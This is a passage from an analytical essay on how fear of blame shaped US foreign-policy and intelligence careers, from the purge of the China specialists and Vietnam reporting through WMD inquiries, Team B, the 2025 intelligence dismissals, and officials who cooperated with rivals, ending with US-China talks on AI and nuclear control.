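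But the four men were China specialists. Thomson explains that the department was ignorant of Vietnam because it had treated the Saigon embassy as an offshoot of the one in Paris and staffed it with French speakers, who could talk to the urban elite but not to peasants. And the knowledge White thought was missing existed at the CIA, where analysts argued for years that North Vietnam was running its own war and that the alliance between China and the Soviet Union was breaking up.

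The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) also rebuilt some expertise by hiring Allen Whiting, who had written a well-known study of China's entry into the Korean War, and Dorothy Avery, another China specialist. But the bureau was tiny. In the early 1960s it had one analyst for South Vietnam and one for the North. Hiring more specialists might not have helped much, though. Thomson observed that the more sensitive Vietnam became, the more completely senior officials shut out the specialists they already had.

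The most direct testimony about candor comes from Joseph Jova, who served under Vincent in Tangier. Jova recalled having to be careful and adding caveats to make sure a report had "an all-American point of view". Thomson says that memories of the China specialists' fate also discouraged honest reporting on the strengths of the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, and the weaknesses of the South Vietnamese president, Ngo Dinh Diem. Thomson also attributes this to the American ambassador in Saigon, who refused to approve such cables.

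There was plenty of candor in Washington. Prados's *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War* describes how Louis Sarris, INR's analyst for South Vietnam, used the military's own statistics in October 1963 to show that the war was going badly. Viet Cong attacks had risen since July, while defections and captures of prisoners and weapons had fallen. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the State Department to promise not to issue military appraisals without consulting the Pentagon.

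Dean Rusk, by then Secretary of State, made roughly that promise but never enforced it. Sarris remained the lead analyst on South Vietnam until about 1970. In September 1965 Thomas Hughes, the head of INR, dissented from an entire intelligence estimate on the bombing of North Vietnam and wrote a sixteen-paragraph alternative. CIA analysts were also blunt, telling the White House in June 1964 that the loss of South Vietnam and Laos would probably not bring down the rest of the region quickly. This contradicted the domino theory, which four administrations had endorsed.

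Analysts from several agencies did back away from a candid judgment in early 1963. They had drafted a fairly gloomy estimate of South Vietnam's prospects, but John McCone, the CIA director, ordered them to interview officials with experience in the country and rewrite it. In the new version, they predicted great progress. Within weeks Diem's government was in crisis. But the pressure came largely from people running the war who didn't want to hear that it was going badly. They would have had that motive even if nobody had ever accused a diplomat of losing China.

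Dissenters on both sides of the Vietnam debate suffered. The State Department sent Paul Kattenburg, a Southeast Asia expert who doubted the war, to a remote assignment. President Johnson froze out McCone, who had argued for hitting North Vietnam harder. This looks more like punishment for disagreeing with the president than for softness.

Analysts in Washington were better protected than diplomats in the field. A diplomat needed the ambassador's approval to send a cable and might one day need Senate confirmation to become an ambassador. Hughes could tell Rusk that he had not become bureau chief to be told what to report, and Rusk let the bureau's reports circulate even though he favored an aggressive policy. Such protection lasts only as long as superiors allow it, as the dismissals of intelligence officials in 2025 showed.

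Candid analysts could also be wrong. INR repeatedly warned that heavier bombing would bring Chinese aircraft into the war. China sent thousands of troops to North Vietnam, but its aircraft never joined the fighting. Alarm about a rival does not always lead to hawkishness, since INR overestimated China's willingness to fight and used that estimate to argue for restraint.

Thomson wrote that senior officials kept quiet on one issue to remain "effective" on the next, and that colleagues tamed dissenters by making them feel welcome. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, argued against escalation so regularly that he became the administration's official devil's advocate. He kept his job until he left in 1966. His colleagues could continue the war feeling that they had heard the case against it.

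**Presidents' fear of blame.** Kennedy had himself criticized Truman's China policy as a congressman in 1949. Thomson thought that Kennedy's narrow victory in 1960 and memories of McCarthy made the new administration especially nervous about Asia. In September 1963 Kennedy said publicly of Vietnam that "we are not there to see a war lost". Kenneth O'Donnell, a close aide, recalled him saying privately that a complete withdrawal would set off another McCarthy-style scare and would have to wait until after the 1964 election.

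O'Donnell published that recollection in 1970, when the war was unpopular and Kennedy's friends had reason to distance him from it. In *Misadventure Revisited*, Betts (1983) doubts that Kennedy planned to withdraw from Vietnam at all, since Kennedy kept sending aid and advisers until his death.

Johnson's statements are more explicit. In a remark from Stanley Karnow's history of the war, quoted in the Foreign Service Journal, he says that losing the Great Society, his program of social reforms, was a terrible thought, but "not so terrible" as being responsible for losing a war to the Communists. He also told the biographer Doris Kearns that Truman and Acheson had lost their effectiveness when the Communists took China, and that losing Vietnam would have done far more damage. He told her this after leaving office, when fear of the right was a convenient explanation for a failed war.

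### Did the presidents know the odds?

Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam: The System Worked* (1979) that presidents generally received realistic advice and escalated anyway because they were unwilling to accept defeat. Their account challenged the idea that leaders had blundered into the war through ignorance.

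The record Betts describes largely supports this. In late 1965 McNamara privately estimated that the United States might need 600,000 troops in Vietnam by 1967, and said that even this number "will not guarantee success". In 1967 the generals told Johnson the war could last another three years with 95,000 more troops, or two years with 195,000 more. Johnson approved 55,000.

If Gelb and Betts are right, the loss of expertise and candor explains much less about Vietnam than Halberstam and White believed, because better reports would have told presidents what they mostly knew already. Presidents' fear of blame holds up better as an explanation. According to Betts, Johnson was trying to avoid attacks from both hawks and doves at home, but he feared the hawks more until the Communists' Tet Offensive of early 1968.

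Despite that fear, Johnson rejected the quick, overwhelming bombing campaign that the air force wanted, partly because he was afraid of bringing China into the war. He did enough to postpone defeat, much as Daniel Ellsberg had argued. Asymmetric blame may therefore produce a long, half-hearted commitment instead of an all-out one, which can do more harm than either winning or leaving.

Sincere belief explains much of the same behavior. Betts writes that until 1968 almost all civilian and military leaders in Washington assumed that South Vietnam had to be saved, and few in Congress or the press questioned this before late 1965. A president who shared that assumption would have escalated even without McCarthy. Johnson's remark in Karnow's book is useful evidence because it concerns his own responsibility for a defeat rather than the harm to the country, but it can't show how much of the policy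 came from fear and how much from conviction.

This evidence suggests that fear of being blamed affected elected leaders most and analysts in Washington least. It also affected policy officials and the diplomats who reported to them, although ambition and loyalty often kept them quiet too. This limits what protecting analysts from punishment can achieve, because a president who fears blame can read an honest estimate and still choose the policy that is easier to defend at the next election.

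### The phrase since Vietnam

"Who lost China?" became a template for blaming diplomats. Loftus writes that their careers suffered again in the 1980s, after the fall of the shah of Iran, an American ally, led to a similar search for culprits. Among diplomats, the phrase has come to mean the scapegoating. AFSA uses it as the title for Service's story, and The Foreign Service Journal retold White's argument in 2021 to praise officials who contradict their superiors. Vincent died in 1972, the year President Nixon went to Beijing. Diplomats now regard him and the others as people who told the truth.

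The idea that Washington can "lose" a country persists. In September 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that the United States appeared to have "lost" India and Russia to China. In the December 2026 dispute over Megaspeed's chips, senators were again looking for someone to blame. Their task is easier than McCarthy's was, because particular officials make export decisions and leave written records of them. No American official decided who would win the Chinese civil war, so the accusers had to treat the diplomats' predictions as if they had caused the result.

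## How intelligence-failure inquiries assign blame

The loyalty boards judged diplomats one at a time, but after a large failure a government more often appoints a commission to explain what its agencies got wrong. If security officials are blamed more for missing threats than for raising false alarms, inquiries into missed threats should end more careers than inquiries into false alarms. The table compares inquiries into four missed threats with two inquiries into one false alarm, the belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs.

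| Inquiry | Main finding | Who was named | Who lost a post | Main reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941–46 (missed threat) | Commanders in Hawaii were unprepared despite warnings | Admiral Kimmel and General Short | Both | A central intelligence agency, in 1947 |
| Agranat Commission, Israel, 1973–75 (missed threat) | Intelligence officers clung to a theory that Egypt would not yet attack | Six officers, including the army chief and the head of military intelligence | All six; the prime minister resigned after protests | More agencies writing their own estimates |
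| 9/11 Commission, 2002–04 (missed threat) | Failures of imagination and of sharing information | Nobody singled out for blame | Nobody dismissed | A national intelligence director and a counterterrorism center |
| 7 October investigations, Israel, 2023–25 (missed threat) | The army thought Hamas was deterred | Senior army and intelligence officers | Heads of the army, military intelligence and Southern Command | More troops on the border |
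| Butler review, Britain, 2004 (false alarm) | Thin sources, with the caveats lost | Nobody singled out for blame | Nobody | Stricter checks on sources |
| Silberman-Robb commission, US, 2004–05 (false alarm) | Prewar judgments almost entirely wrong | Three organizations | Nobody | Source reviews and clearer statements of uncertainty |

Kimmel and Short lost their commands within ten days of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, before any inquiry had reported. A presidential commission found them derelict in January 1942, and a congressional committee reduced the finding to errors of judgment in 1946. General Douglas MacArthur lost about half his heavy bombers on the ground in the Philippines several hours after hearing about Pearl Harbor. Nobody held an inquiry into the loss, and he kept his command.

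Who gets blamed depends a lot on the inquiry's instructions. President Roosevelt asked the 1942 commission to examine failings by army and navy personnel, which left out the White House. The Agranat Commission cleared Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defense minister of direct responsibility, but public anger led her to resign. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the army and the domestic security service investigated themselves. At the end of 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was still in office and had not set up a state commission. The head of the Supreme Court would have chosen its members.

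President Bush's WMD Commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, had similar limits. It took no testimony under oath and, according to its *Overview of the Report*, had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. Its chapter on Iraq says it was not "authorized or equipped to assign blame to specific individuals".

It did criticize three organizations severely. One was the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had judged that aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were unsuitable for conventional rockets. That judgment helped persuade most agencies that the tubes were for enriching uranium, although Energy Department specialists had pointed out that the tubes exactly matched the dimensions of an Iraqi rocket. The commission called the center's work a gross failure. According to CBS News' *Intel Failures Analysts Rewarded*,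 two of the center's analysts whose work was connected to the mistake had received performance awards in each of the previous three years. The Pentagon said the awards recognized their overall contributions.

The commission recommended that the director of national intelligence hold the organizations accountable. PBS (2005) reported that the White House accepted most of the commission's recommendations but set this one and two others aside for further study. Analysts who doubted the intelligence may have fared worse than those who believed it. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) cites a news report that CIA analysts who were concerned about a faulty Iraq source had been "forced to leave".

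In Britain, Lord Butler's review called the failure collective. It specifically said that John Scarlett, who had overseen the government's dossier on Iraqi weapons, should still become head of the foreign intelligence service, MI6, and he did. The people who lost their jobs over the dossier worked at the BBC, which had broadcast a claim that the government exaggerated it. The BBC's chairman and director-general resigned in January 2004 after another inquiry judged the claim unfounded.

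### Do missed threats cost more careers?

Senior people lost their jobs after three of the four missed threats, but none did after the Iraq false alarm in Britain or the United States. That fits the theory, but six inquiries is a very small sample. If three of the six cases had been picked at random for departures, there would have been a one-in-five chance of leaving out both Iraq cases. The two Iraq cases also aren't independent, since the British and American agencies shared sources and made the same mistake.

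The September 11 attacks fit the theory poorly, because they killed almost 3,000 people and no senior intelligence official was dismissed. George Tenet, who was CIA director during the intelligence failures over both September 11 and Iraq, resigned in 2004, citing personal reasons. President Bush gave him the Presidential Medal of Freedom that December. The CIA's inspector general later recommended that a board consider whether Tenet and others should be disciplined, but Tenet's successor refused to convene one.

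Two of the three cases in which people lost posts are Israeli, so the pattern may partly reflect Israeli expectations of officers. Many of those who lost posts were also commanders whose job was to defend something. Kimmel and Short, neither of whom was an intelligence analyst, were blamed for being unready. After a false alarm, there is no commander to blame for that.

The amount of harm doesn't explain the pattern. The Iraq war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis, far more than any of the four surprise attacks. But those deaths were spread over years, and a president's decision to invade came between the estimate and the harm. In the penalty model's terms, this made the analysts' error harder to trace to its consequences.

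The comparison also leaves out most false alarms, because few are investigated. The false alarm over Iraq prompted two inquiries because a war followed and the invaders could search the country. An exaggerated estimate that led only to an unnecessary weapons program would probably have prompted none. Since the missing cases include false alarms whose authors suffered no consequences, the comparison may understate the difference in blame.

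However, raising a false alarm can hurt an official's standing inside an agency. In spring 1973 Israel's army chief, David Elazar, took reports of an Egyptian attack seriously and put the army on alert. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. In October he gave much the same advice, but this time Egypt attacked, and both men lost their posts.

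### Why a cure for one error feeds the other

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganizing agencies cannot prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms weaken over time, and the worst failures usually come from leaders who dismiss correct estimates. The usual remedies include assuming the worst, appointing devil's advocates (Israel set up a unit for this after 1973), and rewarding or punishing analysts. Betts thought each was either impractical or likely to create a new problem while solving the old one.

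Suppose an agency sees 1,000 suspicious military movements, 10 of which will lead to attacks. Under a strict rule, it warns about 56 of the movements and catches 6 of the attacks. After an inquiry condemns it for missing the other 4, it adopts a looser rule, warns about 309 movements and catches 9 attacks. But the chance that any given warning is right has fallen from about 11 percent to about 3 percent. Leaders who have received 300 false alarms may well ignore the next correct warning.

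Betts's argument applies to reforms that only change how readily an agency warns. Reforms that give the agency better information can reduce missed threats and false alarms at once. Blame tends to produce the first kind of reform because it is quick and doesn't require recruiting new spies.

The Iraq estimate is an example of the swing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that American agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. According to the WMD Commission, analysts were "determined not to fall victim again to the same mistake", and the September 11 attacks strengthened their resolve. They came to treat Iraqi weapons as a near certainty. The WMD Commission's *List of Findings and Recommendations* concludes that analysts had required proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Analysts who feared underestimating the threat much more than overestimating it would be likely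 to do this, but so would analysts who sincerely believed that Saddam Hussein was hiding something. The analysts all told the commission that political pressure had never changed their judgments.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote a secret review for the CIA of its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, doubted that inquiries can judge analysts' reasoning fairly. Investigators already know the outcome, and they tend to assume that a wrong answer came from bad thinking. They seldom check whether the same methods produced right answers elsewhere. In Jervis's account of the Iraq intelligence failure, the wrong conclusion was the most plausible one given the available evidence. Careful analysts would probably still have reached it, but with less confidence.

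On Iran, analysts assumed the shah would use force if the unrest became serious, so they took his restraint as a sign that it wasn't serious. Reasoning this way, they couldn't discover their error until it was too late. But the Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of Jervis's book on the two failures, quotes a more forgiving point: "Predicting revolutions is very hard", since even the revolutionaries don't know how things will turn out.

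The Silberman-Robb commission partly agreed with Jervis. It wrote that the assumptions about Iraq had "a powerful air of common sense" even in hindsight, and that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past conduct would have been wrong but much easier to defend. It mainly criticized the agencies for presenting guesses as if secret evidence supported them. An inquiry has a stronger basis for faulting overstated certainty than for punishing people for being wrong, because investigators can check the stated confidence against the evidence available at the time.

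### Confidence levels and the 2007 estimate on Iran

That complaint changed how American agencies write. Their most authoritative joint judgments are National Intelligence Estimates, which the National Intelligence Council produces with analysts from across the agencies. The 2002 estimate on Iraq used labels such as "high confidence" without properly explaining them. The commission found that analysts had also based new judgments on earlier ones without restating the doubts about them, and that phrases like "most agencies believe" could hide a dissent from the agency that knew most about the subject.

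The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of Iran's nuclear intentions, fully explained its terms and separated likelihood from confidence. "Probably" means the chance is better than even, while the confidence level describes how good the evidence is. High confidence generally requires high-quality information or a question that allows a solid judgment. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. For example, the council had low confidence that Iran had "probably" imported some material usable in a weapon. The agencies that collected the intelligence also had to review their sources formally, and the main judgments included disagreements between agencies.

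The estimate opened with the council's high-confidence judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003. In 2005, however, the agencies had expressed high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. High confidence therefore did not guarantee that a judgment was right, as the council's own definition acknowledged. The council and the Energy Department had only moderate confidence that Iran had stopped the *entire* program, and the estimate included this caveat directly below the main judgment.

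Bush later wondered whether the agencies were trying so hard to avoid another Iraq that they had underestimated Iran. The suspicion was reasonable, and Betts's theory would predict such an overcorrection, but the history in Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013) counts against it. In early June 2007, well after the Iraq reforms, the draft estimate essentially repeated the 2005 judgment. Analysts changed it only when new intelligence arrived, and they spent months testing whether Iran had planted it. The finished estimate had 1,500 source notes and an appendix of alternative explanations. Senior officials were still repeating its main findings in early 2012.

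The reforms did cause a different problem. A new rule required analysts to draw attention to any changed judgment, so the estimate opened with the halt in Iran's weapons program and defined "weapons program" only in a footnote. The council used the term to mean designing a weapon and secretly enriching uranium for it. Iran's declared enrichment plants were still running, and they largely determined how soon it could have a bomb. The estimate barely changed the projected date, giving 2010 to 2015 as the likely period.

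The agency heads had approved the estimate as a secret document for specialists. Bush released its main judgments within days because he feared a leak or accusations of a cover-up. Iran's president called the estimate a great victory, and support for new sanctions weakened.

Some of the administration's supporters blamed two officials, Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council, and Vann Van Diepen, who led the work. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, defended them, saying he had spent several afternoons making them prove their case. Neither man's career ended, and Van Diepen took a senior State Department post under the next president. But they had to defend a less alarming judgment against accusations that it was politically motivated, while the people who made the mistaken 2005 judgment attracted much less attention.

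Some want the two errors treated differently. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Decoding the U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (2007) argued that Israel, as the likeliest target, could not risk underestimating Iran and so had to plan for the worst. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, suggested showing such stakes in an estimate with a pie chart, with each slice sized by how much that question mattered. Treverton mentions another option, a chart that plots each event's likelihood against its importance. Leaders can then choose whether to plan for the worst, and analysts don't have to exaggerate to get their attention.

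### Team B

Outsiders can also push estimates upward even without a disaster. In the mid-1970s critics said the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet nuclear forces. They had some grounds, because for several years the agency had underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. A board of presidential advisers proposed that outside experts examine the same secret evidence. William Colby, the CIA director, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

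Team B consisted of three outside panels. The best known, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet aims. Its members were chosen for their more pessimistic views, and no panel represented people who thought the CIA was too alarmed. Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines but suggested that one might exist anyway. It also forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as it turned out to have.

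*Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) treats the affair as one of several cases in which domestic politics led an administration to manipulate intelligence. In Rovner's model, leaders committed to a controversial policy want agencies to endorse it publicly, because people assume that agencies know secrets. President Ford faced a challenge that year from Ronald Reagan, who accused him of weakness toward Moscow. A Senate committee criticized the panel's one-sided membership in 1978, but the panel's members didn't suffer for it. Pipes joined Reagan's White House staff in 1981, and Paul Nitze, another member, became an arms negotiator. The forecasts didn't prevent these appointments, though Reagan may have chosen both men because they shared his views, not to reward them for the forecasts.

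### The dismissals of 2025

Leaders can remove intelligence officials without an inquiry. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. The council had recently reported a broad consensus among the agencies that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had used the alleged connection to justify deporting Venezuelans under a wartime law.

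Gabbard's office told reporters that the two had opposed Trump but gave no examples, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Officials cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had deliberately undermined the president's agenda, and said the removals defended against politicized intelligence (Colorado Politics, *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council*, 2025). Joaquin Castro, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said in a 2025 statement that Gabbard had fired them "for telling the truth".

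In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency had assessed, in a preliminary report, that American strikes set back Iran's nuclear program by only months, whereas President Trump said they had "obliterated" it. CBS News reported that the leaders of the intelligence committees received no reason for the dismissal, and a Pentagon spokesman said only that senior officers serve at the pleasure of the president and the secretary. In a statement from his office (2025), Senator Mark Warner connected the firing to the Iran assessment. The connection is plausible but unproven. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reported that Hegseth dismissed two admirals at the same time, neither of whom ran an agency that had assessed the strikes.

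If the critics are right about both cases, Collins and Kruse were penalized for contradicting the president. Collins's council had described a smaller threat than Trump did, while Kruse's agency had implied that a larger threat remained than Trump said. Penalizing contradiction may discourage candor just as much as penalizing softness would. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and withdrawn clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. The removals continued in June 2026. According to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the acting director of national intelligence removed about 50 people in less than a week that month.

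### Hazards that have not struck

Inquiries lead to new offices as well as ruined careers. The 9/11 Commission proposed a national counterterrorism center, and the Silberman-Robb commission proposed a center on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The government created both. Each center assigned permanent staff to a danger over which the agencies had already been embarrassed, so there would be somebody to question if they neglected it again.

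In *Leadership and Management*, the WMD (Silberman-Robb) Commission complained that nobody at the top was responsible for all the intelligence work on a given subject, such as China, al-Qaeda or the spread of weapons. It proposed "mission managers" to take on that responsibility. The White House (2005) accepted the idea for a limited set of high-priority issues.

Until a hazard causes a disaster, there is no commission to demand an office for it. Investigators could study near misses, as they do in aviation, but the six inquiries here all followed an attack or a war. An official who neglects AI loss of control today may well have retired before anyone appoints a commission to investigate it.

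## Officials who gained from cooperation with rivals

Some officials who cooperated with a rival state rose to the top of the Senate or the Pentagon, so asymmetric blame does not always damage the careers of those who cooperate.

### Ships, warheads and laboratories

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly threatened each other at sea, and ships sometimes bumped. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the two navies promised to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The talks took only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the naval staffs, who treated the subject as practical and kept it away from political attention.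 The agreement needed no Senate vote and met little opposition at home.

It has reduced the danger but not ended it. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, cites a count of more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between American ships and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies.

John Warner led the American negotiators as the Navy's under secretary and had become Navy secretary by the time he signed the agreement. He later served thirty years as a senator for Virginia and chaired the Armed Services Committee. Sea History (2021) printed a tribute from John Lehman, President Reagan's hawkish Navy secretary, who praised Warner's "bold initiative". The agreement clearly didn't harm Warner's career, but it didn't win him his Senate seat. Virginia Republicans preferred another candidate in 1978, and Warner got the nomination only because that candidate died in a plane crash.

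The program to secure Soviet nuclear weapons began with a failed proposal. In August 1991 hard-liners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, and for a few days it was unclear who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed spending up to $1 billion of the Pentagon's budget on aid to the Soviet Union. Their colleagues didn't want to vote for foreign aid during a recession, so the two men dropped the plan in mid-November.

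Nunn tried again with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, briefed senators on what could happen to the weapons if the Soviet Union broke up. The new proposal focused on guarding and dismantling them, and on November 25 the Senate approved it 86 to 8. The measure let the Pentagon take $400 million from its other accounts for this work and another $100 million to transport humanitarian aid. Over the next two decades the program helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Some House Republicans complained that it freed Russia to spend its own money on new weapons, and Congress stopped it from paying for things like housing for retired officers.

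The work became a credential for two of its architects. William Perry, who had helped Carter develop the idea, became defense secretary in 1994 after the Senate confirmed him 97 to 0. Carter ran the program at the Pentagon from 1993 and became defense secretary himself in 2015. It would have been hard to call either man soft, since Perry had overseen the development of stealth aircraft in the 1970s and in 2006 the two publicly urged a strike on a North Korean missile if the North prepared to launch it.

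Nunn stayed in the Senate until he retired in 1997. Many commentators thought his vote against the Gulf War in January 1991 ended his chances of becoming president, but his support that same year for using Pentagon money to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons apparently did not hurt his career. Lugar won three more elections before he lost a Republican primary in 2012 to an opponent who attacked him mainly for siding with Democrats.

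Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had a mixed experience of cooperating with Russian weapons scientists. In February 1992 he visited the secret city where physicists had designed the first Soviet atomic bomb, and the directors of the Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos. Their scientists later worked together on basic physics and on protecting nuclear materials from theft. Hecker remained director until 1997 and received the Enrico Fermi Award, a presidential science prize, in 2009.

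A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs. In 1999 the energy secretary recommended disciplining several people over Los Alamos's handling of an espionage investigation, and newspapers identified Hecker as one of them. The complaint was about the investigation, not his work with Russia, but the episode shows how quickly a spy scandal can make contact with a rival's weapons scientists a danger to the careers of everyone involved.

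### Nixon's opening to China

Richard Nixon appeared to take a much larger political risk. In July 1971 he announced that he would visit China and that Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had already been to Beijing in secret. Prominent conservatives suspended their support for him, and Representative John Ashbrook of Ohio ran against him in the Republican primaries. Ashbrook won about a tenth of the vote in New Hampshire. Nixon made the trip in February 1972 and carried 49 states that November. Kissinger became Secretary of State in 1973.

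The usual explanation is that Nixon's long record of anti-communism protected him. Political scientists have since tested this idea in experiments. Crean (2017), in *With Fear and Favor*, gives more weight to a change in public opinion that began years earlier. In 1954, when the purge of the China specialists was ending, the Pentagon forbade cadets at the military academies to debate whether the United States should recognize Communist China. As a result, West Point forfeited a debate against Rutgers.

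In 1963 Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, said in a speech that Communist rule in China would last. The press liked the speech and nobody important condemned it. Three years later leading academics told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States should change its policy of isolating China, and press coverage was again very favorable. Crean describes Nixon as "pushing on an open door" by the time he took office.

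Polls in the 1960s found that Americans had come to see China as a greater threat to peace than the Soviet Union. Crean argues that this fear increased support for contact, because a hostile China that was going to last seemed too dangerous to ignore. If that is right, an official can favor cooperation and still treat the rival as a serious threat. The argument from Nixon's credentials is also weaker, because liberals and professors were among the first to test public opinion.

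### The arms controllers who paid

The day after Warner signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, Nixon signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). These agreements limited long-range nuclear missiles and defenses against them. The Senate approved the treaty on missile defenses by 88 votes to 2. But Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, thought the negotiators had conceded too much on missiles, and the administration soon replaced most of the senior staff of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Lieutenant General Royal Allison, who had represented the military chiefs in the talks, lost his post under pressure from Jackson and retired.

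Paul Warnke met opposition before he had negotiated anything. A former Pentagon official, he had written in 1975 that the United States should try restraint and see whether the Soviet Union followed. In 1977 President Carter nominated him both to direct the disarmament agency and to lead the next round of SALT. Paul Nitze, the Team B member, testified against him. On March 9 the Senate confirmed him as director by 70 votes to 29, but as negotiator by only 58 to 40.

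The second vote was a warning to Carter. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one, and 40 had just shown that they distrusted the man who would negotiate it. Warnke resigned in October 1978, before the treaty was finished, and never ran an agency again. But he had gotten the job, and he returned to a successful law practice, so his penalty was much lighter than the China specialists'.

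### What might separate the two groups

The table sets six plausible conditions for cooperating safely against cases that support them and cases that don't fit.

| Condition | Case that supports it | Case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish credentials | Nixon had them and Warnke did not | General Allison was a career military officer and still lost his post |
| A sponsor in Congress | Nunn and Lugar built the majority for their program | The Incidents at Sea agreement had no sponsor and needed none |
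| Money for the agencies involved | The laboratory exchanges funded work for American scientists | The Nunn-Lugar program at first took money from other Pentagon accounts |
| Low publicity | Naval staffs settled the Incidents at Sea agreement quietly | Nixon visited China on live television |
| Verification | Americans could watch Russians cut up missiles | The second SALT treaty had detailed rules for checking compliance, but the Senate never approved it |
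| A recent scare | The Nunn-Lugar program followed the coup attempt in Moscow | The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended any hope of ratifying the second SALT treaty |

The last row suggests that a scare helps when both sides fear the same accident, such as a collision or a stolen warhead, but hurts when the rival has attacked someone.

Hawkish credentials probably help officials who cooperate with rivals. As Reagan's arms negotiator, Nitze exceeded his instructions in 1982 by working out a compromise on missiles with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods. Both governments rejected it, but Nitze kept his job. Warnke, who lacked such credentials, probably would not have kept his after doing the same.

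Whether cooperation limited American weapons may matter more than any of the other six differences. The Incidents at Sea agreement required the Navy to change how it sailed, but not to give up any ships, and the Nunn-Lugar program destroyed the other side's weapons. SALT limited American weapons, so the services and contractors who wanted them had a reason to attack the negotiators. One exception is the 1987 treaty in which Reagan agreed to destroy an entire class of American missiles. Some conservatives were furious, but the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. The treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy many more missiles than the United States did.

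Picking cases by their outcome can make almost any of these conditions look important. Suppose 100 officials lead talks with a rival, and 90 of them are hawks because presidents prefer to send hawks. If half the hawks and half the others are later promoted, anyone who studied only the 50 successes would find 45 hawks and miss that being a hawk made no difference. Half a dozen cases are also far too few to test six yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 64 ways.

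The record also leaves out officials who wanted to propose cooperation but decided against it. They left no agreement to study, and fear of blame would have affected them most. It also leaves out negotiators whose careers were uneventful, and there must be many of them. The successful cases do show that officials aren't automatically penalized for cooperation. The evidence that cooperation itself *advanced* a career is much weaker, and the best examples are Perry and Carter.

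### Talks with China about AI

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, traces the groundwork to five years of unofficial talks that Brookings convened. The statement included no way to check compliance, but it also didn't require either country to give up a weapon, which made it fairly safe for the officials behind it.

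The two governments had already met officially once on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The meeting achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

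The meeting doesn't seem to have hurt the career of Chhabra, who now heads national security policy at Anthropic. But he had led the development of American export controls, as Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* notes, so critics would have struggled to portray him as soft. In December 2025 he testified to a Senate subcommittee on how to counter China in AI. In his prepared testimony, he said the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to keep the American lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*.

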